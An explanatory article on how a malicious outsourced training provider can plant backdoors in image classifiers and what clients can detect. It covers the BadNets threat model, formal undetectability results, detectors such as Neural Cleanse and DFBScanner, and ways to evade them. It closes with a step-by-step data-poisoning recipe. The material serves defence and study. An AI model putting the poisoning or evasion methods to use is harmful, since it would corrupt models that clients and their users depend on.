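# What a malicious training provider can change, and what the client can still detect

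## How outsourced training works and where a provider can cheat

In outsourced training, a client pays a provider to train a machine-learning model. The client sends data, a description of the model and instructions for training it. The provider runs the training, which can take many processors several weeks for a large model, and sends back the trained model. The client saves the cost of the hardware but cannot directly observe the training.

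A provider that is dishonest, or that an attacker has broken into, can use this position to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever the input has a certain secret property, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works normally. For a model that classifies photographs, the trigger can be a few bright pixels in one corner or a yellow sticky note on a road sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described this threat for outsourced image classifiers in *BadNets* and built working examples. What a client can still detect depends on which part of the training the provider tampered with.

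### Parameters, loss and training steps

Suppose a client wants a classifier for German traffic signs. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) presents a benchmark for this task with 51,840 photographs in 43 classes, which gives the example a realistic scale.

A neural network classifier assigns an image to a class by repeated arithmetic. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels enters as 6,912 numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds offsets, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same to those results with its own weights. The last layer produces 43 numbers, one per class, which the client reads as probabilities, choosing the class with the highest. The weights and offsets together are the parameters, though both are often called "weights". The architecture is the number of layers, the size of each,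 and the non-linear function it applies. The most accurate entry in the benchmark's 2011 competition combined many networks of one design, each with about 1.5 million parameters, based on the layer sizes that Stallkamp and colleagues list.

In an honest run, those 1.5 million numbers start out random, and nobody sets them individually. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A common loss for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The total loss is the sum over all the training images.

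The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats. Each step replaces Θ with Θ − ηg, where Θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing g over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so the program uses a mini-batch, a small random selection of images, and draws a new one for each step.

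The benchmark has about 39,000 training images, roughly three quarters of its total. With mini-batches of 100, one pass through them takes about 390 steps. The winning team made around 25 passes for each network, which would be nearly 10,000 steps at that batch size, and took about two hours per network on the hardware of the time. A client could do this job at home, but it serves here as an example of larger jobs, which clients outsource because training is expensive.

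Gu and colleagues note that finding the parameters with the lowest possible loss is too hard in practice, so trainers settle for methods that usually get close. Two honest runs from different random starting points end with different parameters of about the same quality. A client who receives 1.5 million parameters therefore has no correct set to compare them with.

The client can measure how well the model performs. Low loss on the training images is weak evidence of this, because a network can partly memorise them. The client therefore keeps back a validation set, which is a set of labelled images not used in training, and counts how many the finished model classifies correctly. The share of untriggered images it gets right is its clean accuracy. The validation images have to be independent of the training images. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 photographs of each physical sign as a car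 drove past it, and they kept all 30 in the same set, since otherwise the test set would have contained near-copies of training images. Their final test set has 12,630 photographs, or 30 each of 421 physical signs.

### One job from upload to delivery

Suppose the client has collected its own photographs, in the same numbers as the benchmark, because the real benchmark is public and a provider could download the test images. The client uploads the 39,000 training images with their labels, a description of the architecture, and instructions that fix the loss, the learning rate, the mini-batch size and the number of passes. It keeps the other 12,630 images to itself. The client has prepared all the materials itself, so it knows everything about the process up to this point.

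The client cannot see which data the provider's program loads. The provider may load the 39,000 images unchanged, or it may add images, alter some or change their labels. The client also cannot see the random numbers, which set the starting parameters, determine which images go into which mini-batch and, in many set-ups, control small distortions of each image. In each of the thousands of training steps, the program runs a mini-batch through the network, computes a loss, works out the gradient and updates the parameters. The client cannot check that the loss was the agreed one. A log showing the loss falling is not independent evidence, because the provider writes the log. After the last step, the provider can still change individual parameters before sending the file.

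Once the provider delivers the model, the client holds every parameter, can run the model on any image and can examine the network layer by layer. This is white-box access, and not every client gets it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, study the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) of large language models in the cloud. When the model is proprietary, the client supplies the data and settings but never receives the parameters, and can only query a model that the provider keeps running. Such a client has black-box access, and must also trust that the model answering each query is the one the provider trained.

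Because the client can't see the training, the provider can also cheat in simpler ways. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and receives a model that had one pass over 50,000. A provider might also start from a cheaper base model than the one named in the contract. These frauds save the provider money but tend to produce a somewhat weaker model, whereas a backdoor saves no money and need not weaken the model.

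### The acceptance rule and the provider's two goals

In the *BadNets* threat model, the client does not fully trust the provider. The client fixes the architecture, receives parameters from the provider and measures the model's accuracy on its own held-out validation set. It accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a target, a*, and rejects it otherwise. Gu and colleagues suggest that the client could base a* on its knowledge of the field, the accuracy of a simpler model it trains itself, or the service agreement.

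Stallkamp and colleagues report that on traffic signs, a linear classifier that needs little compute, and that a client could train in-house, got 95.68% of the test images right. People averaged 98.84%, and the winning group of networks reached 99.46%. A client might reasonably require 98%, which allows 252 mistakes on the 12,630 test images. If honest training would have produced a model with 99% accuracy, and so about 126 mistakes, the provider's tampering can add another 126 before the client rejects the model. Raising the target shrinks this margin but also makes the client more likely to reject honest work, because accuracy at this level depends on a few difficult cases. One overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning entry's errors.

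The provider can do whatever it likes during training. Gu and colleagues allow it to add examples with labels it chooses, change settings such as the learning rate and mini-batch size, and set the returned parameters by hand. Earlier research on poisoning, which means adding or relabelling training examples to corrupt a model, usually gave the attacker control of a fixed share of the data and no control over the training algorithm. That assumption fits an outsider who slips bad examples into someone else's data, but a provider holds all the data and runs the training program.

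The provider lacks only the client's validation set. This is a small handicap, because the provider has 39,000 images of the same kind and can set some aside to estimate how its model will score.

Within these terms the provider has two goals. Write F(x; Θ) for the class that the network assigns to image x when its parameters are Θ. Let Θ_adv be the parameters that the malicious provider delivers, and Θ_hon those that honest training would have produced. Let P(x) equal 1 if image x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the class that the attacker wants for x. The goals are then:

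1. The accuracy of F(x; Θ_adv) on the client's validation set is at least a*.
2. For every x with P(x) = 1, F(x; Θ_adv) = l(x), and l(x) differs from F(x; Θ_hon).

In the traffic-sign case, P might pick out every image with a yellow square on the sign, and l might assign a speed-limit class to all of them. A stop sign with a yellow square is then classified as a speed limit. This is a targeted attack, in which the attacker decides the exact output. Gu and colleagues also count untargeted attacks, where any wrong class will do. For an attack with a single target class, the second condition makes sense only for signs of the other classes, because the honest answer and the attacker's answer are the same when a sign already shows the chosen speed limit.

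The first condition covers the validation set, where P(x) is 0 for every image unless the client has included the trigger by accident, and the second covers images where P(x) is 1. The validation score therefore does not limit what the model does with triggered images. A model with 100% clean accuracy could carry a backdoor that works every time. Adding more ordinary images to the validation set does not help.

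This also separates a backdoor from cruder sabotage. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier attack on a system that many users train jointly, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. The model made these errors with or without a trigger, so a validation set would have exposed the attack. They also distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an honestly trained model go wrong. An adversarial example exploits a flaw that nobody put there, and the attacker must search for an alteration that works. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the alteration first and trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be something that draws no attention on a street.

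### Why the provider cannot attach a second network

Gu and colleagues rule out the simplest backdoor design, which uses a separate network to detect the trigger, because the client specifies the architecture. In that design, one network classifies signs normally, a second only detects the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's class if the trigger is detected and the first network's answer otherwise. The detector would need its own layers, so the delivered parameters would not match the number and sizes of layers the client specified, and the client would notice as soon as it tried to load the file.

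The provider therefore has to find values for the existing 1.5 million parameters that make one network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues trained unmodified architectures on poisoned data for handwritten digits and American traffic signs, and found that they had enough capacity for this, which had not been obvious in advance. The resulting network has the right number of layers and parameters, and the part that responds to the trigger sits among the parts that recognise signs.

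Fixing the architecture protects the client less than it seems to, because it rules out only the crudest backdoors and the provider can still hide others in the parameter values. Even this protection depends on the client loading the delivered parameters into its own copy of the network. A client that runs a ready-made package from the provider, or queries a model on the provider's servers, cannot be sure the model has the architecture it ordered.

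### Whether the threat is realistic

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) argue in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* that a malicious training provider is unrealistic, because outsourced training is rare in practice and firms that offer it would suffer irreparable harm to their reputations if they planted backdoors. They prefer to study data pooled from many contributors, some of them malicious, which is the setting their own defence addresses.

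Reputation gives a company some reason not to cheat as a matter of policy. A cloud business with thousands of customers has little to gain from corrupting one traffic-sign model and a great deal to lose. But a backdoor harms the company's name only if somebody finds it, so the deterrent is no stronger than the client's means of detection, and an accuracy test on ordinary images provides none. The attacker may also be someone who doesn't have the firm's reputation at stake. Jin and colleagues define their attacker as a "misbehaving or compromised" provider, and one of their examples is an employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and removes the poisoned examples once training is over. An intruder with access to the training machines could do the same. In either case, the firm might sincerely vouch for the model it delivers. Dawson and colleagues consider this sort of privileged access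 and say that it would be a catastrophic failure of operational security, which is a fair description of its severity but does not indicate how often it happens.

There is a little evidence, now old, on how closely people check models that others have trained. In the workshop version of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular public collection of trained models. Each entry was supposed to list a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could confirm they had the right file. Twenty-two entries had no checksum. For one well-known network, the listed checksum did not match the file that users downloaded, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The mismatch may well have been innocent, but it suggests that a swapped file could have stayed up for some time. Even a matching checksum would only have shown that the file was the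 one its publisher posted, not how the publisher had trained the model.

Whether outsourcing is rare depends on what counts as outsourcing. Dawson and colleagues give no figure for how common it is. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had only indirect evidence of demand, such as the hourly price of a large Amazon machine reaching its $144 ceiling two days before a major conference deadline. Renting a machine is a milder form of outsourcing because the client runs its own training program, although the machine's owner still controls the hardware.

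Better numbers exist for related practices. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% said that they take models from third parties and fine-tune them, and only 24.3% said that they use no third-party models at all. Like the traffic-sign client, those who fine-tune third-party models don't see the original training, but they download a finished model instead of commissioning one. *BadNets* treats the two cases as closely related, and the backdoor works in much the same way in both. In the same survey, 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data. This figure does not measure the share who outsource training, because the question concerned access by outsiders in general, and a firm that sends its data to a contractor under a confidentiality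 agreement could truthfully answer no.

Grosse and colleagues also argue that backdoor research tends to overestimate what an attacker can do. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, a range that few respondents' circumstances would allow. This criticism applies to outsiders who must get their examples in through public sources, but not to a provider, which can alter as much of the data as it wants.

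Outsourced fine-tuning of language models became common after 2022. OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 and reported the next year that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. Jin and colleagues, who also cite cloud services from Amazon, Google and Oracle, describe the cloud as the dominant platform for customising large models. However, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

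On this evidence, the claim that outsourcing is rare no longer holds for fine-tuning. It may still hold for contracts like the traffic-sign client's, where a provider trains an image classifier and hands over the parameters, but these figures are not enough to tell. Knowing how many other firms outsource doesn't help a client that has already done so. That client needs to know how likely it is that its own provider, or someone with access to the provider's machines, has tampered with the model.

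This debate includes no figures on that likelihood. Gu and colleagues made their backdoored models themselves to show that it was possible, and Jin and colleagues present the malicious employee as a possible attack, not as an incident. Neither work reports a real provider caught planting a backdoor in a client's model. The case for taking the threat seriously rests on the provider's opportunity to cheat and on laboratory demonstrations. Even a lack of known cases would be only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that meets both of the provider's goals passes the acceptance test, and the provider holds the poisoned images that would prove the backdoor's origin and can delete them.

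## Listing what the provider controls and what the client can test

Whether a check protects the client depends on what the attacker could do and what the client can see. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) defines by the attacker's capabilities and goal. The goal here is always a model that meets the accuracy target and behaves as the attacker intends when the trigger appears. The capabilities vary, because a backdoor can also come from someone with much less power than a training provider.

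### Three attackers and the evidence they leave

Suppose the traffic-sign client trained its own classifier but bought some of the photographs. A dishonest seller could add a yellow square to some stop signs and label them as speed limits. If the client labels the photographs itself, the seller can only put the square on signs that really show the speed limit, and hope the network learns to rely on it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this partial control. The seller can't change the loss, the parameters or the random numbers, and the poisoned images have to look innocent because the client holds all of them.

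An attacker who supplies only code writes the training program, or a library that it loads, and the client runs that code on its own machines. The code can alter images in memory, compute another loss or change parameters before saving them. The attacker has to plan all this without seeing the client's data, and the code stays with the client, where somebody might read it.

A training provider can do everything these two can, without the client seeing. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that such an attacker can use as much poisoned data as it wants, since it never has to reveal that it changed the dataset. The provider also controls the random numbers used in training, which Vaikuntanathan and colleagues list as a point of attack alongside the data, the training algorithm and the finished model.

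| | Data supplier | Code supplier | Training provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | Its own images and sometimes their labels | Data, loss, random numbers and parameters, while the program runs | Data, loss, random numbers and parameters, at any time before delivery |
| Clean test images | Reliable, unless the same supplier sold them | Reliable | Reliable, if the client kept them back |
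| Black-box access | The client queries its own model | The client queries its own model | Reliable only if the client runs the model itself |
| White-box access | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider hands over the parameters |
| Training data in the client's hands | Includes the poisoned images | Lacks anything the program altered in memory | May differ from the data the provider used |
| Training logs | Come from the client's own program | Come from the suspect program | Come from the provider |

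A client that outsources training can therefore rely on its own test images and on the delivered parameters, if it receives them. It can rely on the parameters only in that it knows they are the numbers it will deploy. The 39,000 training images it sent are not evidence of what happened during training, but they are still useful because several of the tests below need clean, labelled images. At most, the client can use the logs to catch a careless provider.

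### Four questions behind the word "detection"

Researchers use "detection" for several tasks, and a method that is good at one may be no help with the others. A client could be asking any of these:

1. Does this model contain a backdoor?
2. What is the trigger?
3. Does this particular input carry the trigger?
4. Can the client remove the behaviour and keep the model?

Before it accepts a delivery, the client mainly needs to know whether the model contains a backdoor. Some detectors, such as BARBIE (2025), report only this and do not identify the class the attacker chose. DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, identifies the class but not the trigger. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) count a detection as correct only if the detector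 also identifies the class correctly.

An input filter checks each image as it arrives. Guo and colleagues note that it has to be fast because a self-driving car cannot wait for the result. A filter can protect a model in use, but it has nothing to detect until somebody presents a sign with the trigger on it, so the client can't use it to decide whether to accept the model.

Finding the trigger can help remove the backdoor. The defender in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to correctly labelled images and fine-tunes the model on them. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, a large improvement, but some triggered images still worked. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes complete removal without damage to normal performance as an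 unsolved problem.

A search for backdoors may turn up a small pattern that forces one class in a model that nobody tampered with. Networks learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. A client deciding whether to deploy the model should worry about such a pattern whatever its origin, but to accuse the provider, the client has to show that someone planted it.

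### How to score a test

If a test flags 30% of backdoored models and 18% of clean ones, its distinguishing advantage is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. A test that flags every model never misses a backdoor, but its advantage is zero. Guo and colleagues score detectors by the true positive rate, the share of backdoored cases the detector flags, and the true negative rate, the share of clean cases it passes. The advantage is the sum of those two rates minus one.

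The client can't work out from the advantage alone how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored, because that also depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. If 100 of 10,000 delivered models had a backdoor, the test above would flag 30 of them and 1,782 of the 9,900 clean models, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored. A much better test, which flagged 97% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones, would flag 97 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so about half of the flagged models would be backdoored. If backdoors are rare, a flag is a reason to investigate further, not proof that the provider cheated.

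Many detectors return a score and leave the user to choose a threshold. The TrojAI programme therefore compared detectors mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC means the scores separate the two groups well, but a client with one model still needs to know where to set the threshold.

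### What "undetectable" means

When one detector misses a backdoor, another might still find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes much of the field as a cat-and-mouse game of this kind. Its definitions cover every test in a class, including tests nobody has invented yet.

They compare two training procedures. The honest one returns a model h. The tampered one returns a model h̃ together with a secret key, whose holder can change an input slightly and so flip the model's output. The backdoor is undetectable, relative to that honest procedure, if every efficient test A satisfies

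|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]| ≤ negl(n).

The left side is the distinguishing advantage. The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training and in the test. The security parameter n measures how hard the secret is to find. "Efficient" means running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every further power of 1/n as n grows.

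The versions differ in what the test receives. For black-box undetectability, A can send the model any inputs and read the outputs. For white-box undetectability, A receives the model's full description, including every parameter. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is stricter because a tester who has the parameters can also run every query that a black-box tester could. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for tests that use only averages over ordinary data. A client that checks only overall accuracy is running this weaker kind of test.

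Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor. A client that can only query its model therefore has no general test that works, though inspecting the parameters might reveal that particular construction. The paper's white-box results, which assume the client can inspect the parameters, cover two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. They rule out a test that works on every architecture, but they do not show that a provider could hide a backdoor from such a client in an ordinary traffic-sign classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also think data poisoning would probably be detectable with white-box access because known tests can pick up its traces, so practical tests are still worth running against more common attacks.

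These guarantees are computational, so a test with unlimited time might still succeed. Statistical undetectability covers such tests too. It is based on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. One such event is a test flagging the model, so no test's advantage can exceed the distance between the distributions of honest and tampered models.

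In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a result of this kind for white-box access. The first layer of their network must be a fixed random matrix that reduces n input numbers to m, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The distance is then at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. If the first layer reduced the 6,912 numbers of a sign image to 69, √(m/n) would be about 0.1, so the guarantee is not always tight.

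This backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas the one in the traffic-sign example forces a speed-limit label. With unlimited time, a client could find such a pair of inputs by exhaustive search. The pair would not prove that the provider planted a backdoor, because Bogdanov and colleagues show that honest models of this type also contain such pairs. The provider's advantage is knowing a pair without having to search for it.

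### What accuracy testing can show

Suppose a client tests the model on 10,000 images, drawn independently from the same distribution as the images it will classify in use, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The client can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 0.03%. For other test sizes, the 95% limit after a perfect score is about 3 divided by the number of images.

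A trigger that occurs once in a million images is well below that limit. The chance that 10,000 images include at least one with the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the client would need about three million images.

The traffic-sign client's test is weaker than this calculation implies. The client accepts up to 252 errors, so one misread sign with a yellow square would go unnoticed among about 126 ordinary errors. Its 12,630 photographs also show only 421 physical signs, 30 times each. If the trigger is a sticker, it appears in all 30 photographs of a sign or in none, so the client has about 421 independent chances to find one. Even a perfect score would only show that fewer than about 0.7% of signs cause errors.

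More test images would lower these limits but not solve the problem, because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears after delivery. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources a loan classifier to a provider, who secretly sells customers a way to get their loans approved by altering the last digits of the amount they request. The bank's test data might contain no altered applications, even if they are common among customers who have paid the provider. Similarly, an attacker could later put a yellow square that appears in no test photograph on every stop sign in a street.

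### Tests that look for poisoned training images

A backdoored network has to give two kinds of image the same label. In the traffic-sign case, the speed-limit class contains real speed-limit signs and other signs with a yellow square. The activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers it produces for each image just before the class scores, often differ between the two kinds. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both look for that difference.

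Spectral signatures takes the activations of all the training images with one label, subtracts their average from each, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It scores each image by its squared position along that direction. Suppose the class has 2,000 clean images and 200 poisoned ones, and the activations of each group lie close to a single point, with the two points a distance d apart. The average lies one eleventh of the way from the clean point to the poisoned point. A clean image then scores about (d/11)², and a poisoned image scores about (10d/11)², which is 100 times as much. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains.

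Activation clustering uses the same numbers but divides the images of each class into two groups. The division is fairly arbitrary in a clean class, but in a poisoned class one group may be small and clearly separate. A person can then look at the images in that group.

Both tests need the images the model was trained on. Jia and colleagues rule out the tests for outsourced training because the client cannot trust the provider's claim about which dataset it used. If the traffic-sign client runs its own 39,000 images through the delivered model, there is no second group to find, because none of those images has a yellow square. Asking for the training set does not help either, because the provider can delete the poisoned images before handing it over.

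The tests are still useful if the provider is honest but a data supplier is not. In that case, the poisoned photographs are among the images the client sent. However, a supplier can prepare poisoned images that the network learns to represent much like clean ones. Jia and colleagues describe one such attack, Adaptive Blend, which keeps the correct labels on some triggered images and hides random parts of the trigger.

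### Neural Cleanse

A client with the finished model and some clean images can search for the trigger. It could paste squares and stickers onto the images and check whether the predictions for many of them change to the same class, but this works only if one of the pasted patterns is close to the real trigger. A client with white-box access can search better by computing how a slight change to each pixel would change each class score, then adjusting the pattern by gradient descent, much as training adjusts parameters.

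Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, does this for each class in turn. It describes a possible trigger by a pattern p, which gives the colours, and a mask m, whose entries between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Applying them to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For a possible target class t, the method chooses m and p to minimise

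Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ · (sum of the entries of m).

Here f is the model, L is the usual classification loss, and the sum Σ runs over clean images from the other classes. The left-hand term is small when the pattern makes the model classify those images as t. The right-hand term is small when the mask covers little of the image, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The model's parameters stay fixed.

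Every class has some pattern that makes the model predict it. For example, a large enough picture of a speed-limit sign, added to most images, makes them look like speed-limit signs. Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is much smaller than these natural patterns, so it looks for a class whose mask, the area the pattern covers, is unusually small. It identifies such outliers using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a single extreme value barely affects.

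Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 62, 58, 71, 66, 60, 74, 64, 69, 57 and 21. The median is 63. The distances from the median are 1, 5, 8, 3, 3, 11, 1, 6, 6 and 42, and their median is 5.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 8.15, which estimates the standard deviation if the values are normally distributed. The mask of size 21 is 42 below the median, or about 5.2 estimated standard deviations. The usual threshold is 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model and reports that mask's class as the target.

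If the smallest mask had been 48 instead of 21, it would have been only 1.8 units below the median, and the model would have passed. A provider can exploit this by using a larger or more diffuse trigger. Jia and colleagues also evaded the test by lowering the learning rate on poisoned data, without changing the trigger.

The threshold also produces more false alarms when a model has many classes. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two units below the median. At least one class would do so in about 21% of clean models with ten classes, and in about 63% of those with 43. Real mask sizes don't fit these assumptions exactly, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 38% of runs on clean traffic-sign models. The client can raise the threshold, but would then miss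 more backdoors.

The search also takes time because it repeats the optimisation for every class. Yu and colleagues measured about 73 minutes for one 43-class traffic-sign model on a graphics processor. A client checking a single delivery could wait that long.

### Newer reconstruction and margin detectors

Later methods do not assume that the trigger is a small patch. PT-RED looks for the smallest change that, when added to every pixel value, makes the model classify images of one class as another. It considers each ordered pair of classes, which means 1,806 pairs for a 43-class model. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features instead of pixels, so it can find triggers such as a slight warping of the whole image. These methods work best when the attacker used roughly the kind of trigger that the method searches for.

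MM-BD (2024) looks for backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. For each class t, it searches for an input z, which need not look like a real image, that maximises the margin g_t(z) − max_{k≠t} g_k(z), where g_k(z) is the model's raw score for class k. Backdoored models tend to respond to the trigger with extreme confidence, so the target class should reach an unusually large margin. The method needs no clean images. However, a class with very distinctive natural features can also reach a large margin, which causes false alarms and can hide the real target.

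Yang and colleagues correct for this with class subspace orthogonalization. They explain it using a linear classifier in which the weights of a clean class are a sum of that class's training images. If the search can use only inputs at right angles to those images, the highest score for a clean class is zero. The attacker's target class still scores above zero because its weights also contain some of the trigger. In a real network, the method uses ten clean images of each class to identify the internal features that mark the class, then subtracts a penalty from the margin when the search relies on those features.

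On traffic signs, this cut MM-BD's false alarm rate from 24% to 14%. Its detection rate rose from 52% to 78% for a small-patch trigger in 0.1% of the training images, from 10% to 48% for a faint chessboard pattern, and from 24% to 36% for triggers that change with each image. Yang and colleagues deliberately used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, which makes detection harder. They ran each detector five times on only ten backdoored models per attack, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

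They also tested an attack in which the trigger causes images from only seven of the 43 classes to be classified as the target. The attacker limits the effect to those seven by adding the trigger to some images from the remaining classes and leaving their labels correct. The improved detector found 92% of ordinary seven-class patch attacks but only 58% of these.

Yu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with ten kinds of attack and usually a poisoning rate of 10%. It included 720 backdoored and 78 clean traffic-sign models.

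| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 54.2% | 12.8% | 0.41 |
| FeatureRE | 37.1% | 14.1% | 0.23 |
| MM-BD | 41.1% | 17.9% | 0.23 |
| BARBIE | 86.7% | 61.5% | 0.25 |
| DFBScanner | 99.0% | 0% | 0.99 |

BARBIE flags so many clean models that its advantage is lower than Neural Cleanse's, even though its figures in the first column are strong.

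DFBScanner performs best by a wide margin. It reads only the last layer, which turns internal features into class scores, and calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight. It then compares the pattern across classes with the average pattern of clean models. The calculation takes about a millisecond and needs no images. Across all four datasets, it flagged 97.2% of backdoored models and just under 1% of clean ones.

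The traffic-sign client would have trouble repeating this. Yu and colleagues set the thresholds with 160 clean and 864 backdoored models that they had trained for the purpose, and a client that outsources training because of its cost will not have such a collection. They also tried the method without that collection, by looking for outliers in a pool of about 25 clean models of each architecture and up to three backdoored ones. This worked nearly as well, but a client that receives only one model has no pool to compare it with.

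The detector also depends on the attacker not knowing about it. When Yu and colleagues kept the last layer of a clean model fixed while planting the backdoor, DFBScanner found only 2.5% of the traffic-sign backdoors. The backdoored models lost an average of 2.25 percentage points of clean accuracy. That loss would lower a model with 99% accuracy below the client's 98% target, so the accuracy test might catch a provider that had evaded the detector.

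TrojAI compared detectors more broadly, testing them on models that the competing teams had not seen. One team's parameter analysis reached an AUC of 0.99 on a round of malware classifiers but 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Reese and colleagues found that parameter analysis worked best on small models with clean and backdoored reference models available. Trigger reconstruction was slower but scaled better to larger models, and they consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach. They do not extend that judgement to today's large language models, where the number of possible text triggers makes the search computationally infeasible and a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

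## Adding triggers to part of the training images

The simplest way for a provider to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data and then train the network as agreed. This requires only a short program that pastes a pattern onto images and changes their labels. The provider does not have to alter the loss, edit any parameters or choose any random numbers.

### How poisoning works

Suppose the provider wants the traffic-sign classifier to read any sign with a yellow square as an 80 km/h limit. It would proceed as follows:

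1. Select some of the training images that show other signs.
2. Overlay the yellow square on each of them.
3. Change their labels to "80 km/h".
4. Put them into the training set and train as usual.

*Diversity Matters* (2026) formalizes this attack. With N training images and a poisoning rate r, the attacker can alter at most B = ⌊rN⌋ images, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker replaces each selected image and its label, (x_j, y_j), with (τ(x_j), y_t), where τ adds the trigger and y_t is the target class. At a rate of 10%, the traffic-sign provider would alter 3,900 of the 39,000 images.

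Gu and colleagues instead kept the original images and added copies with the trigger. Adding 3,900 copies brings the training set to 42,900 images, 9.1% of which carry the trigger. The same photograph of a stop sign then appears twice, once plain and labelled "stop", and once with a yellow square and labelled "80 km/h". The square is the only difference between the two, so the network can fit both labels only by responding to it.

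Early in training, the network gives "80 km/h" a low probability for a stop sign with a yellow square, so the loss is high. Changing the parameters so that the network responds to yellow squares lowers the loss on all 3,900 poisoned images at once, so gradient descent tends to find this change. The network then also responds to squares on signs outside the training set, so it has learned a backdoor and not just memorized particular photographs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, though not always for simple patches.

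Poisoning adds little training for the provider. With mini-batches of 100, one pass over the training set takes 429 steps when copies with triggers are added, compared with 390 without them. A provider that replaces images instead of adding copies does no extra training.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used a standard network that reached 99.5% accuracy after honest training. They tested two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean image could activate the backdoor.

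In the single-target attack, the trigger makes the network read one chosen digit as another. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs, with the single pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. Each network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder attack, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. This network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network.

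Some of these attacks worked only after Gu and colleagues changed the training step size and mini-batch size, which a provider can do but a data supplier cannot.

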